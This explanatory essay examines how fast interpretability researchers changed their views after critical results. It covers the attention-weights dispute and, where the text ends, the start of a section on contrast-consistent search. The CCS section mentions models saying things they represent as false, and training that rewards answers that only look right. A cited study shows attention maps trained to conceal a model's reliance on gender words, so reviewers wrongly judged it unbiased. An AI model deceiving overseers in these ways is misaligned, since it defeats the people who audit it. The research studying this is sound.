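# How fast interpretability researchers changed their minds after critical results

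## How can the speed of a research community's change of mind be measured?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Automatic training sets the numbers used in that arithmetic, so the network can translate a text or answer a question without anyone having written down how. Its engineers can read every number and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Many of the researchers who study this problem in language models, the systems behind chatbots, call their approach mechanistic interpretability because they want to recover the steps of the computation.

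Interpretability researchers study activations. A network processes an input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands of them, from which the next layer starts. This list is called the activation. At a given layer, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru" produce slightly different lists. If the model represents the first sentence as true and the second as false, that difference should show up somewhere in the lists.

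A linear probe is the simplest way to look for a representation of truth in a model's activations. The researcher collects activations for a few thousand statements, labels each statement true or false, and fits one weight for each number in the activation. For a new statement with activation a, the probe's score is w · a + b, the weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. A positive score counts as "true". Probes take little compute and are often accurate, but it is easy to read too much into them. If most of the false statements in the training set contained the word "not", the probe may have learned to detect "not". Careful researchers therefore also test a probe out-of-distribution, on statements from a different source or in a different style than the training examples.

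Even an accurate method may add nothing. To show that it was worth inventing, a new method must beat a baseline, which is a simpler method such as a linear probe or asking the model whether a statement is true. The fairest comparison uses a downstream task, one that people can state and score without mentioning interpretability, such as flagging harmful requests to a chatbot. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained that interpretability needs these comparisons more than most fields do because nobody has an answer key for the concepts that a language model uses. Researchers therefore can't check an interpretation against the truth, and a better result on a downstream task is one of the few substitutes.

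For a long time, few researchers ran comparisons that could count against a claim. The blog post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* criticizes most studies for relying on stand-in measures, such as how accurately a method could rebuild the original activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that researchers still often validate methods by intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing. Under that standard, a claim can stand for years because nobody has run the comparison that would undermine it.

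Researchers eventually put three well-known ideas through that comparison, or a similar one. The first was that attention weights, which set how much each input word contributes to a step of a model's computation, explain the model's output. The second was contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a truth-like direction in activations without labels by requiring a statement and its negation to get opposite answers. The third was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active units out of a very large set, in the hope that each unit stands for one concept.

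### Five dates and the lags between them

Belief revision, a change in how confident researchers are in a claim, happens in private. Some of the events around it leave a public record with a date, and five of them recur in all three episodes:

1. The claim: researchers publish the method or the finding.
2. The first public result against it: someone publishes an experiment or a proof that weakens the claim.
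3. The acknowledgement: the original authors, or the method's leading proponents, accept in public that the criticism holds, at least in part.
4. The change in what teams work on: a group that had invested in the method moves people elsewhere, or says that it will.
5. The change in what outside users do: people who had no part in building the method stop using it, or start using it differently.

A lag is the time between two of these dates, and what it measures depends on which two. A long lag between claim and criticism may only mean that nobody had checked the claim, or that nobody outside one company had the model needed to check it. The lag between criticism and acknowledgement is closer to what people mean by changing one's mind. The lag between acknowledgement and outside use reflects how far news travels and how much effort it takes to switch.

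Acknowledgement by the original authors is listed separately because readers give it so much weight. In one experiment in *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, participants' mean belief in a contradicted finding was 58.6 when the original authors ignored the contradiction and 20.8 when they acknowledged it.

Dating these events takes some judgement. Conference papers often circulate for months before the conference, so the sensible date for a result is the day it first became public in any form, including a blog post. Acknowledgements tend to come in stages. In *Sparse Autoencoders*, an invited talk at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, Nanda (2024) set out to assess the evidence for SAEs and the biggest problems with them, but the Google DeepMind interpretability team, which he leads, did not step back from SAEs until March 2025. Whether his acknowledgement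 dates from the talk or the later announcement depends on how much doubt one requires, and the choice changes the lag by about three months. When a method's own proponents publish the damaging result, the lag is zero. When a criticism has not yet been acknowledged, only the minimum lag is known, and leaving such cases out of a comparison would make the field look quicker to change its mind than it is.

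### The traces that belief leaves

Between the dated events, one has to infer belief from what researchers do in public. Public statements are the most direct evidence and probably the most delayed, since a researcher can doubt a method for a long time before saying so publicly. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence that researchers hold back their doubts. It surveyed 327 active researchers in natural language processing (NLP) and found that 67% agreed that most published work in the field was of dubious scientific value. When asked to guess how many colleagues would agree, respondents underestimated the share by 19 percentage points. One explanation Michael and colleagues offer is that critics are less likely to voice their views in public. If so, a reader who relies on blog posts and talks will date the loss of confidence too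 late.

Team priorities are harder to fake because moving people takes effort, but they reflect other motives as well as belief. A group may drop a method because its main author left or a more urgent problem came up. Researchers may also lose interest, which is largely why people abandon hypotheses in psychology, according to *Psychology, replication & beyond*. Conversely, a team with serious doubts about a method may put more people on it for a year in the hope of fixing it. Deprioritisation, a public decision to put less work into a method without declaring it useless, is therefore weaker evidence of a change of mind than it looks.

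Tool releases lag behind changes in opinion. A group that publishes a large set of trained autoencoders planned the work months earlier, so the release reflects what the group thought then. The files stay online, and newcomers download them because they are free and come with instructions.

Citations are easy to count, but critics have to cite the paper they attack, so a wave of criticism raises the count while confidence in the paper falls. Citation counts are a somewhat better measure over longer periods. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* shows that citations of psychology papers decline after failed replications, but the study is observational, so other causes may explain part of the decline.

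Counting papers by topic has the same weakness, and the result also depends on which conferences are counted. *Position* (2026), a paper on explainability research, used a language model to classify conference papers. The model marked about 27% of those from ACL 2025, a language-processing conference, as mechanistic interpretability, compared with about 8% of those from CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference.

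Estimates of staff per research agenda come closest to measuring commitment, but they are rough. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, part of an overview of AI safety research, gives the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time staff, so the number could fall by half and still be within the range.

### Polls and prediction markets

The obvious way to measure this is to survey researchers. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) argues that where beliefs are implicit, a survey is often the only way to study them in a large group, despite low response rates and inaccurate self-reporting. If someone had asked the same few hundred interpretability researchers every six months how likely they thought it was that SAEs would beat a linear probe, the lag between a critical result and a change of mind would be easy to see. Nobody appears to have done this, though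 there are several one-off surveys that each relate indirectly to the three episodes.

The 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues came closest to the attention debate. It asked whether respondents agreed that the majority of research in the previous five years on building explainable models was "on the wrong track", and asked the same about research on interpreting black-box models. Michael and colleagues motivated these questions by citing papers from both sides of the 2019 dispute over attention weights. But the statements cover whole research programmes, so someone who had given up on attention weights and moved to a better method could disagree with both, as could someone who still trusted attention weights completely. The respondents were also only about 5% of the researchers who qualified, and the United States was heavily overrepresented. For measuring changes of mind, the survey's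 most useful finding may be that researchers badly misjudged their colleagues' opinions. They expected 47% of colleagues to agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in language processing, but only 17% did.

Two surveys fall on either side of the peak of interest in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but they asked different questions, so differences between their results may not show a change of mind. Experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) named mechanistic interpretability among the research directions that excited them most. Less than a year later, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) asked specialists to rate areas of AI reliability and security research from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, and ranked the areas by the product of the two averages. "Feature and circuit analysis", the area that sounds closest to work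 on SAEs, came 60th of 76. "Eliciting latent knowledge", the problem that CCS addresses, came 39th, and "Validating and applying interpretability methods" came 13th.

This difference is not good evidence that confidence collapsed, because the two projects asked different people different questions. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers and got answers from 53, each of whom rated only a few areas, so the 60th place rests on seven ratings of importance and six of tractability. Raters disagreed more widely about only one other area. The survey also closed on 4 March 2025, before Google DeepMind's announcement later that month, so it could not capture any reaction to it. The high rank for validation is a little more informative, since the raters of that area agreed closely with one another. It is at least consistent with specialists thinking that testing the existing tools was worthwhile.

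The 2026 *Position* paper also includes a questionnaire of 43 explainability researchers and practitioners, but it covers the methods they use. For instance, 18 said they use models that are interpretable by design. The methods people use are only indirect evidence of what they believe, with all the problems described above.

Prediction markets ought to do better, because a market price moves from day to day and would date a change of mind precisely. Several questions on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, bear on SAEs. The most concrete is *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. Casper, a researcher and critic of the field, had listed ten things that a forthcoming SAE paper by the AI company Anthropic might contain, with a probability for each. The paper contained three of them, the ones he thought likely. The question was whether at least eight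 of the ten would have happened by 26 May 2025, and it resolved NO. That outcome is weak evidence about SAEs. Even an enthusiast could reasonably have bet on NO, because researchers would have had to achieve five of the remaining seven, and Casper had given none of those seven more than a 25% chance of appearing in the paper.

The Manifold market *Is superposition true?* concerns the hypothesis behind SAEs, that a model's activations are a compressed mixture of many sparse, interpretable features which combine linearly. Its probability stood at 46%, with eight traders. Its creator plans to settle the question by a poll and lists researchers having abandoned the area as one sign for NO. The market therefore can't be an independent check on fashion, because fashion partly determines how it resolves. Other questions have even fewer traders. Manifold's *Do Anthropic's training updates make SAE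 features as interpretable?* had two, and its probability was 50%.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a similar site without play money, gave more attention to a question that is easier to settle. In *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published*, 75 forecasters gave a median estimate of about 7,000 preprints for 2021 through 2026. That number measures the volume of work, so a paper refuting a method counts the same as a paper proposing one.

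### Why a fast correction can be a wrong one

Even exact dates and short lags would not show that the researchers had ended up believing the right thing.

Imagine a community that gives a new method a 60% chance of working. In odds, that is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Then four negative results come out, and suppose each of them is half as likely to occur if the method works as if it does not. Bayes' rule tells the community to multiply its odds by one half for every independent result:

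| Independent negative results | Odds that the method works | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 43% |
| 2 | 0.375 | 27% |
| 4 | 0.094 | 9% |

Four independent negative results would lower confidence in the method to about 9%. But if all four teams had downloaded the same trained autoencoders, and those had a fault in their training, the experiments would fail together whether or not the method works in general. They would then count as one piece of evidence, and confidence should be about 43%. A community that fell to 9% within a month would have a very short lag but far too much confidence in its new opinion, and the researchers who looked stubborn for staying at 43% would have been correct.

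Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss four separate failures as one unlucky batch. One cannot tell from the dates whether the failures were independent, so one has to check which models, data and tools the experiments shared.

The lag between a critical result and a change of mind doesn't show whether the change was justified, and researchers disagree about that. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga recalls how excited mechanistic interpretability researchers were about SAEs in 2023 and 2024. He writes that colleagues now tell him SAEs don't work and imply that he should find another topic, which he considers an overcorrection. This is one person's anecdote, but a measure based only on lags would count the episode he describes as a success.

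These three episodes are known because they became famous, and fame shortens some lags. Better dating would not remove this limit. A widely discussed method attracts sceptics with time and computing power, whereas an obscure claim of the same quality may never be seriously tested, in which case its lag is infinite and appears in no list. Critics also managed to weaken the claims in all three cases, so the cases cannot show how often sound results lose their following for bad reasons. They can show how corrections happened and what seemed to delay them, but not how fast interpretability researchers typically change their minds. If they misrepresent the average claim, they probably make the field look faster than it is.

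## What became of attention weights as explanations after 2019?

Attention came into language processing through machine translation. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues built a network that gave every word of the source sentence a weight each time it produced a word of the translation. When they plotted the weights, the largest often fell on the source word with the matching meaning. Other researchers added the same component to networks that sort texts into categories, and most of the later dispute concerns these simpler models. A film-review classifier with attention works in four steps:

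1. The network turns each word into a list of numbers.
2. A recurrent encoder reads these lists in order and computes an activation h_t for each position t, carrying information along from word to word. The usual choice, a bidirectional LSTM, reads the text forwards and backwards, so every h_t may contain traces of every word.
3. The attention component scores each activation and turns the scores into weights α_t, which are positive and sum to 1.
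4. The network adds up the activations in proportion to their weights and computes the output from the sum: ŷ = σ(θ · Σ α_t h_t). Here θ is a list of learned numbers, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 (a negative review) to 1 (a positive one).

Researchers thus got one number per word without extra work. They shaded each word by its weight, and the resulting heat map appeared to show what the model had relied on. In 2016 one group wrote that "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", which Jain and Wallace (2019) quote in *Attention is not Explanation* as a summary of the common view. They list similar claims in papers on topics from image captions to health records. Researchers on both sides of the later dispute had helped spread the idea. Byron Wallace had co-written a 2016 paper that presented attention as a source of interpretability,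 and Sarah Wiegreffe, who would co-write the best-known reply to his 2019 paper, had worked on a 2018 paper about explainable prediction of medical codes.

Because of step 2, the weight α_t belongs to the activation at position t, not to the word itself, and the heat map doesn't show this difference. *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2020) gives the example of a film review in which the activation at the word "movie" consists of 80% "movie" and 20% "the" and "good". A large weight there doesn't show that the word "movie" mattered.

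### Shuffled weights and unchanged predictions

In February 2019 Jain and Wallace tested the assumption that attention weights are a faithful explanation, meaning one that reflects how the model actually reached its output. As far as they knew, nobody had formally evaluated this. If the assumption held, they expected the weights to agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights to lead to a different prediction.

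They trained models on seven two-way classification datasets, four question-answering tasks and one task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. The classification data included film reviews, tweets about drug side effects, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. The models had to sort the summaries by whether the patient had diabetes, or by type of anemia. Average text length ranged from 8 tokens (words or word-pieces) in the easiest question-answering puzzles to 2,188 in the anemia summaries.

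The agreement test compared attention with two measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how much the output moves when the word's input numbers change slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out importance is the change in output after deleting the word. The test then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. With no ties, a τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

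For the bidirectional LSTM, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class, and the average τ between attention and leave-one-out ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. With a much simpler encoder that transforms each word separately, the average τ with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This contrast supports the paper's diagnosis that the weak correlation comes from recurrence, which lets every activation include information from the whole text.

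Jain and Wallace acknowledge that long texts contain many irrelevant words, and that noise in the order of these words lowers Kendall's τ. But noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and those two measures agreed with each other clearly better than either did with attention, except on the sentence-pair task. Jain and Wallace couldn't rule out that attention picks the top few words correctly and goes wrong only further down. This is a real gap in the correlation result, because the top few words matter most to someone reading a heat map.

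"Attention is not Explanation" (2019) tested in two ways whether different attention weights would change a model's prediction. The first was to shuffle the weights at random 100 times for each text and record the median change in output. In many texts the output barely changed, even when the original weights were concentrated on one word. The second was to run an optimiser on each text to find weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). Jensen-Shannon divergence measured the difference between the two sets of weights, from 0 for identical sets to a maximum of about 0.69. In a large share of texts, the search got close to that maximum.

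"Attention is not Explanation" uses a negative film review as its main example. The model's output for the review was 0.01. The original attention weights emphasised "waste", and the output stayed at 0.01 under alternative weights that emphasised "was". Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

The formula in step 4 shows how this can happen. The output depends on a weighted average of the numbers θ · h_t, one for each word, so the weights matter only to the extent that these numbers differ. Suppose the encoder has spread the review's gloomy tone over the whole text, so that three words have the values −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7. Any weighted average lies between −4.7 and −4.5, which σ turns into an output between 0.009 and 0.011, so no choice of weights can change the classification. Now suppose the encoder has kept each word's information separate, with −11.5 for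 "waste" and 0 for the other two. A weight of 0.4 on "waste" gives 0.01, and moving that weight to another word gives 0.5.

When the model predicted diabetes from medical summaries, changing the attention weights did change the prediction, as heat maps of those weights would suggest. This was probably because a few words in the summaries give the diagnosis away. Jain and Wallace treated the result as an exception, but it was also an early hint that whether attention weights explain a prediction might depend on the task.

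Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith worked independently on the same problem and released *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) in June 2019, the month Jain and Wallace presented their results at a conference. Their test was easier to pass, because it ignored everything before the attention layer and checked only whether the weights rank the activations by their effect on the output. In trained classifiers for Yahoo questions and for IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews, they set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and reran the last layer. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen weight.

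In the models that Serrano and Smith report in most detail, neither removing the largest attention weight nor removing a random one changed the predicted class for 84% to 90% of test documents. For another 8% to 12%, only removing the largest weight changed it, so the weights carry some information. Serrano and Smith then removed activations from the top of a ranking until the predicted class changed, because a good ranking should need few removals. In each of the sixteen models with an encoder that mixes neighbouring words or sentences, a gradient-based ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the reverse. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits what Jain and Wallace had seen with their simple encoder.

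### The reply and its four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but challenged the experiments with alternative weights. They had already made the theoretical part of their case in a blog post on Medium. After the online discussion that followed, Jain and Wallace revised their paper, thanking both critics and acknowledging that the alternative weights might be unlikely under the attention component itself and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations.

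The full reply came out in August 2019, six months after the original paper. Wiegreffe and Pinter mainly objected that Jain and Wallace never produced a rival model. Jain and Wallace took a trained network, detached the attention weights from the component that computes them, and overwrote the weights separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so their search for alternative weights could adjust 179 numbers to match one output. Wiegreffe and Pinter were not surprised that it succeeded. They added that attention offers one explanation among possibly several, and that finding another doesn't make the first one false.

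They then ran four tests on six of the seven classification datasets, leaving out the tweets because some had disappeared from Twitter. They used the same kind of LSTM as Jain and Wallace and scored the models by F1, a measure of accuracy on the positive class that runs from 0 to 1.

The simplest test replaced the learned weights with uniform ones, so that every word counted equally. If a model does as well without learned attention, its attention weights can't explain much. On the two news datasets F1 hardly changed, falling from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both as unsuitable for settling the question. F1 fell most on the diabetes dataset, by about 0.07. The small drops somewhat weaken the evidence from the shuffling experiment, because shuffling the weights is bound to have little effect where a model doesn't need attention.

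Next they trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points, or seeds, to see how much attention weights vary when nobody is trying to change them. The weights were stable on SST, a set of single sentences from film reviews, but differed widely between copies on diabetes summaries with a negative label. The extreme alternatives that Jain and Wallace had found for such summaries therefore look less remarkable, since ordinary retraining also produces large differences. But this variation is still a problem for using the weights as an explanation. If two equally good models trained on the same data highlight different words, a heat map from either one is a poor guide to what the data support, though each map could still be faithful to its own model.

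In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter froze the LSTM's weights and used them in a simpler network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. Useful weights should help this network too. They compared the LSTM's weights with uniform weights and with weights the simpler network learned itself. The LSTM's weights performed better than both on all four remaining datasets.

For the last test they trained a rival model from scratch, in place of the separate edits to each text. Its training loss for each text was

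TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(α_a ‖ α_b),

where a is the rival and b the original model. TVD measures how far apart their predictions are, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets the reward for moving the weights away. The rival has to find one set of parameters that works for every text, which is much harder than editing each text's weights separately.

Such rivals did exist. On all four datasets Wiegreffe and Pinter found models whose weights differed from the original by more than 0.4 in Jensen-Shannon divergence and whose F1 matched the original. They concede that this lends support to the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. But for a given loss of agreement in predictions, the trained rivals could move their weights much less than Jain and Wallace's per-text search had, and they call the earlier picture a considerable exaggeration. They then fed a rival's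 weights into the simple network from the third test:

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform weights | Simple network, uniform weights | Simple network, frozen LSTM weights | Simple network, frozen rival weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
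| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

On three of the four datasets, the simple network did much worse with the rival model's weights than with the original's. On anemia it did just as well, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed partly to skewed data and partly to the rival model's weights having stayed closer to the original's. The diabetes figure should be read with some care because the rival model's own F1 there had fallen to 0.690. IMDB is the clearest case, since the rival model did as well as the original, scoring 0.905, but the simple network's score fell to 0.700 when it used the rival's weights.

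Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded from this that the earlier work had not disproved attention as an explanation, because the original weights capture something about which words matter and the alternatives mostly do not. This is a good reply to the claim that attention weights are arbitrary, but a weaker defence of heat maps. If the weights help a second network, they mark words that are generally useful for the task, but the LSTM may still have reached its decision in another way. The IMDB rival shows that a model can classify just as well with weights that highlight unhelpful words. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves wrote that their results should give pause to researchers looking for one true, faithful account of a model's decision.

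The two papers disagreed less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that attention agrees poorly with other measures of importance in recurrent models, and their own experiments confirmed that alternative weights exist in some tasks. The papers differed over the burden of proof, because Jain and Wallace thought nobody should present the weights as explanations without first showing that they were, while Wiegreffe and Pinter thought the weights could still be used as explanations unless someone produced a proper counterexample for the task at hand.

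### Which kind of explanation?

Much of the remaining disagreement came from different uses of the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter had pointed out that some researchers use it for any account that people find convincing, and under that definition a second explanation is no objection to the first. In their 2020 summary for general readers, they imagine a system that forecasts rain. It might justify its forecast by citing air pressure and cloud formations, or by saying that the god of thunder is angry. The first answer is more plausible, but if the system really based its forecasts on the god of thunder, the second would be the faithful one, and its designers would badly need to know that.

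Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing plausibility with faithfulness and should evaluate them separately. They describe an imaginary tool that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People make better decisions with the tool because they can trust the model when the highlights look sensible, but the highlights reflect nothing about how the model works. A study therefore can't establish that attention is faithful by measuring how much people like heat maps or how well they perform with them.

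Jacovi and Goldberg also identified different assumptions behind the two sides' experiments. Jain and Wallace had assumed that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs must be reasoning similarly, so two very different explanations for one decision discredit the method. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply leaned more on the assumption that two models which make the same predictions must use the same reasoning, which is why they insisted on training a whole rival model. Neither assumption is obviously true, and Jacovi and Goldberg did not endorse them. They worried more that researchers treated faithfulness as all or nothing. Every method eventually fails by that standard, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and a determined critic can always find an input where the two differ. They wanted a graded measure that would let someone call a method faithful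 enough for a particular task or type of input.

A paper in October 2020 came at the dispute from another side. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, observed that nearly everyone in the debate wanted to know which input words mattered most for a prediction, and that the person asking was usually a model developer. Other tools already existed for exactly that purpose. Saliency methods score each input word by its effect on the output. One common version is

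saliency of word i = (gradient of the output with respect to x_i) · x_i,

where x_i is the list of numbers that represents the word at the input. This score follows the whole computation from the words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one point in the middle, after the encoder has already mixed the words. It is also cheap, since it requires only one extra pass backwards through the network. Bastings and Filippova pointed out the irony that critics had been judging attention by its agreement with gradients, and asked why anyone who trusted gradients that much would not simply use them.

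This is the baseline argument from the previous section applied to explanations, and it would hold even if attention were moderately faithful. But it depends on saliency methods being reliable, and Bastings and Filippova acknowledged that researchers had found some of them producing unreliable results. Deleting a word also creates a text unlike any in the training data, so the output may change because the text is strange rather than because the word is important. Bastings and Filippova allowed that attention might be useful in other ways, such as helping people finish a task faster, and thought it worthwhile to study what attention does inside a model.

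### Where specialists stood by 2022 and after

*Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey that Bibal, Cardon and colleagues published at a language-processing conference in May 2022, brought the arguments together. It covers papers that explicitly build on the first two, and its overview table lists 28, including three surveys. The survey shows which positions people had defended in print but not how many held each, because Bibal and colleagues did not poll researchers or count how many papers reached each conclusion. They found a large literature whose contributors often failed to cite one another, and in which most papers based their claims on one or two tasks of their own choosing.

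Several papers in the survey added evidence against attention weights as explanations. One of the most worrying for practical use was by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models on gender-biased data while penalising attention to words such as pronouns. The models still used those words, but the heat maps no longer showed it, and people who looked at the maps wrongly judged the models unbiased. Other researchers looked for the cause. Mohankumar and colleagues, for instance, found that an LSTM's activations are very similar from one position to the next, as in the three-word example above. They changed the training to make the activations more diverse and reported that the attention weights became more faithful.

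Another group of papers found that whether attention weights work as explanations depends on the task. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues had shown in 2019 that in tasks with a single input text the attention component acts as little more than a gate. In translation and in tasks that compare two texts, altering the learned weights seriously reduces performance, and the weights agree with measures of importance. This complicates the arguments on both sides of the original dispute, because most of their experiments were on single-text classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) also supports a dependence on task. Its attempt to extend the adversarial training method to question answering and sentence-pair tasks did not produce different attention distributions.

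*Order in the Court* (2021) cast doubt even on the part of Jain and Wallace's argument that Wiegreffe and Pinter had conceded. It compared attention with several established explanation methods and found only slight agreement between any of them. If the established methods don't agree with each other, attention's failure to match one of them is weaker evidence against it than it seemed in 2019. Jain and Wallace had partly anticipated this problem by checking that gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other, but they checked only those two methods.

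Bibal and colleagues did not say which side was right, and they considered how to evaluate faithfulness an open question. They saw promise in isolating the part of attention that affects the output and in training attention to match the words that people mark as important. The second approach can make heat maps more convincing and sometimes makes models more accurate, but Jacovi and Goldberg argued that agreement with human judgement is not evidence of faithfulness.

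Specialists had also begun to use attention to study how a model works in general, rather than why it made one decision. Bibal and colleagues call this global explanation. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain many attention components in many layers, whereas the classifiers in the 2019 dispute had one. Researchers have found that some of these components track grammar, for example by linking verbs to their objects. Such findings can be correct even if Jain and Wallace were right about everything they tested. Specialists were still debating the older question in February 2024, when *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* returned to the two 2019 papers and noted that both positions rested mainly on experiments.

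### What reached people outside the debate

Most people who build models with attention are not specialists in explanation, so they are more likely to meet the dispute in a general survey, where the accounts are short and not always accurate. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that Jain and Wallace created weights similar to the trained model's that produced a different result. In fact, they found very different weights that gave the same result. The survey also cites Vashishth and colleagues for the conclusion that attention weights are interpretable but omits their restriction of this claim to certain tasks, though it treats the broader question as open.

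*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) describes the experiments accurately and advises researchers to be extremely careful when drawing conclusions from attention patterns. But the same passage begins by calling the weights a direct indication of which parts of the data are most important to the model, so a hurried reader could come away with either view.

Some applied researchers responded to the criticism by trying to repair attention. *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) recalls that Jain and Wallace's claim "surprised the field" and notes that, to its author's knowledge, no technique yet dealt directly with the weakness they had exposed, attention's vulnerability to small disturbances. It still aims to make models interpretable through attention, and tries to make attention more robust. This is a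 kind of change of mind, but a count of papers on attention and interpretability would record it as continued support.

The warning reached medicine, where some of the early claims had come from, within two months. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (April 2019) applied Jain and Wallace's tests to models that read clinical notes. Across both collections of notes and every prediction task, the recurrent model's attention agreed only modestly with gradients. The paper warns against concluding that a model made a prediction because it attended to certain words. Doctors have more reason than most users to heed this, because a heat map that highlights a sensible symptom may persuade them to accept a prediction based on something else.

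The 2022 survey can't show how many clinical modellers heeded the warning. Bibal and colleagues included only papers that explicitly take up the 2019 dispute, so their table would omit a paper that presents a heat map as the model's reasons and cites neither side. Measuring outside practice would require sampling applied papers from each year, whatever they cite, and recording how they describe the weights. The examples here come from surveys and studies by researchers who already knew of the debate, so they probably make outside users look better informed than they are.

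A recent example of careful use of attention weights comes from research on why language models sometimes produce a word after an instruction to avoid it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (January 2026) compared a model's attention when it obeyed with its attention when it failed. At the point of decision, the forbidden word received more attention than the negation in both cases, at 0.012 against 0.006 when the model obeyed and 0.011 against 0.006 when it failed. Looking only at the failures would have supported a convincing but wrong explanation, that the model failed because it attended to the forbidden word and overlooked the "do not". The paper also notes that attention weights show where information is routed and do not directly indicate whether the model uses it.

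## How quickly did contrast-consistent search lose its standing as a truth detector?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) aimed to find out from a model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true, even when it outputs the opposite. Language models can output falsehoods because they learn by imitating human text, misconceptions included, and because further training on human ratings can reward answers that only look right. A linear probe trained on labelled statements could read the activations instead of the output, but nobody can supply labels for questions people can't answer. Those are the questions on which researchers would most want to check a system more capable than themselves.

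In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to find a model's representation of truth without labels. A clear yes-no question has exactly one right answer, so that representation should classify either "yes" or "no" as true and the other as false. Burns and colleagues expected few other features inside a language model to behave this way. If so, searching the activations for a direction with this property should find truth, or something close to it.

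### How the method works

CCS has five steps:

1. Write each question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair, and exactly one of the two texts is right.
2. Run both texts through the model and record an activation for each, usually at the last word and in the last layer.
3. Normalise the two groups separately. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Without this step a probe would find the most obvious difference between the groups, which is the final word.
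4. Fit a linear probe that turns each normalised activation into a number between 0 and 1, called p+ for the "Yes" text and p− for the "No" text. Training never uses the correct answers. It adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs: (p+ + p− − 1)² + min(p+, p−)².
5. To answer a question, average p+ and 1 − p−, and choose "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

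The first term of the loss rewards consistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy that term by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller of the two numbers towards 0. A few examples show how the terms combine:

| p+ | p− | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
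| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The row with 0.4 shows the lowest loss a probe can get while ignoring its input. A probe that gives every text the same number p has a loss of p² + (2p − 1)², which is smallest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.20. A probe with a loss above 0.20 on new questions therefore does worse than one that always outputs 0.4.

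The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "Yes", because a probe that gets every question wrong can have as low a loss as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and reported the better accuracy, so even a useless probe would score at least 50%. They described a way to choose between the readings without labels but did not use it in these evaluations.

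### What Burns and colleagues claimed

They tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging film reviews, sorting articles by topic and answering common-sense questions. The averages below leave out one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 62.8% |
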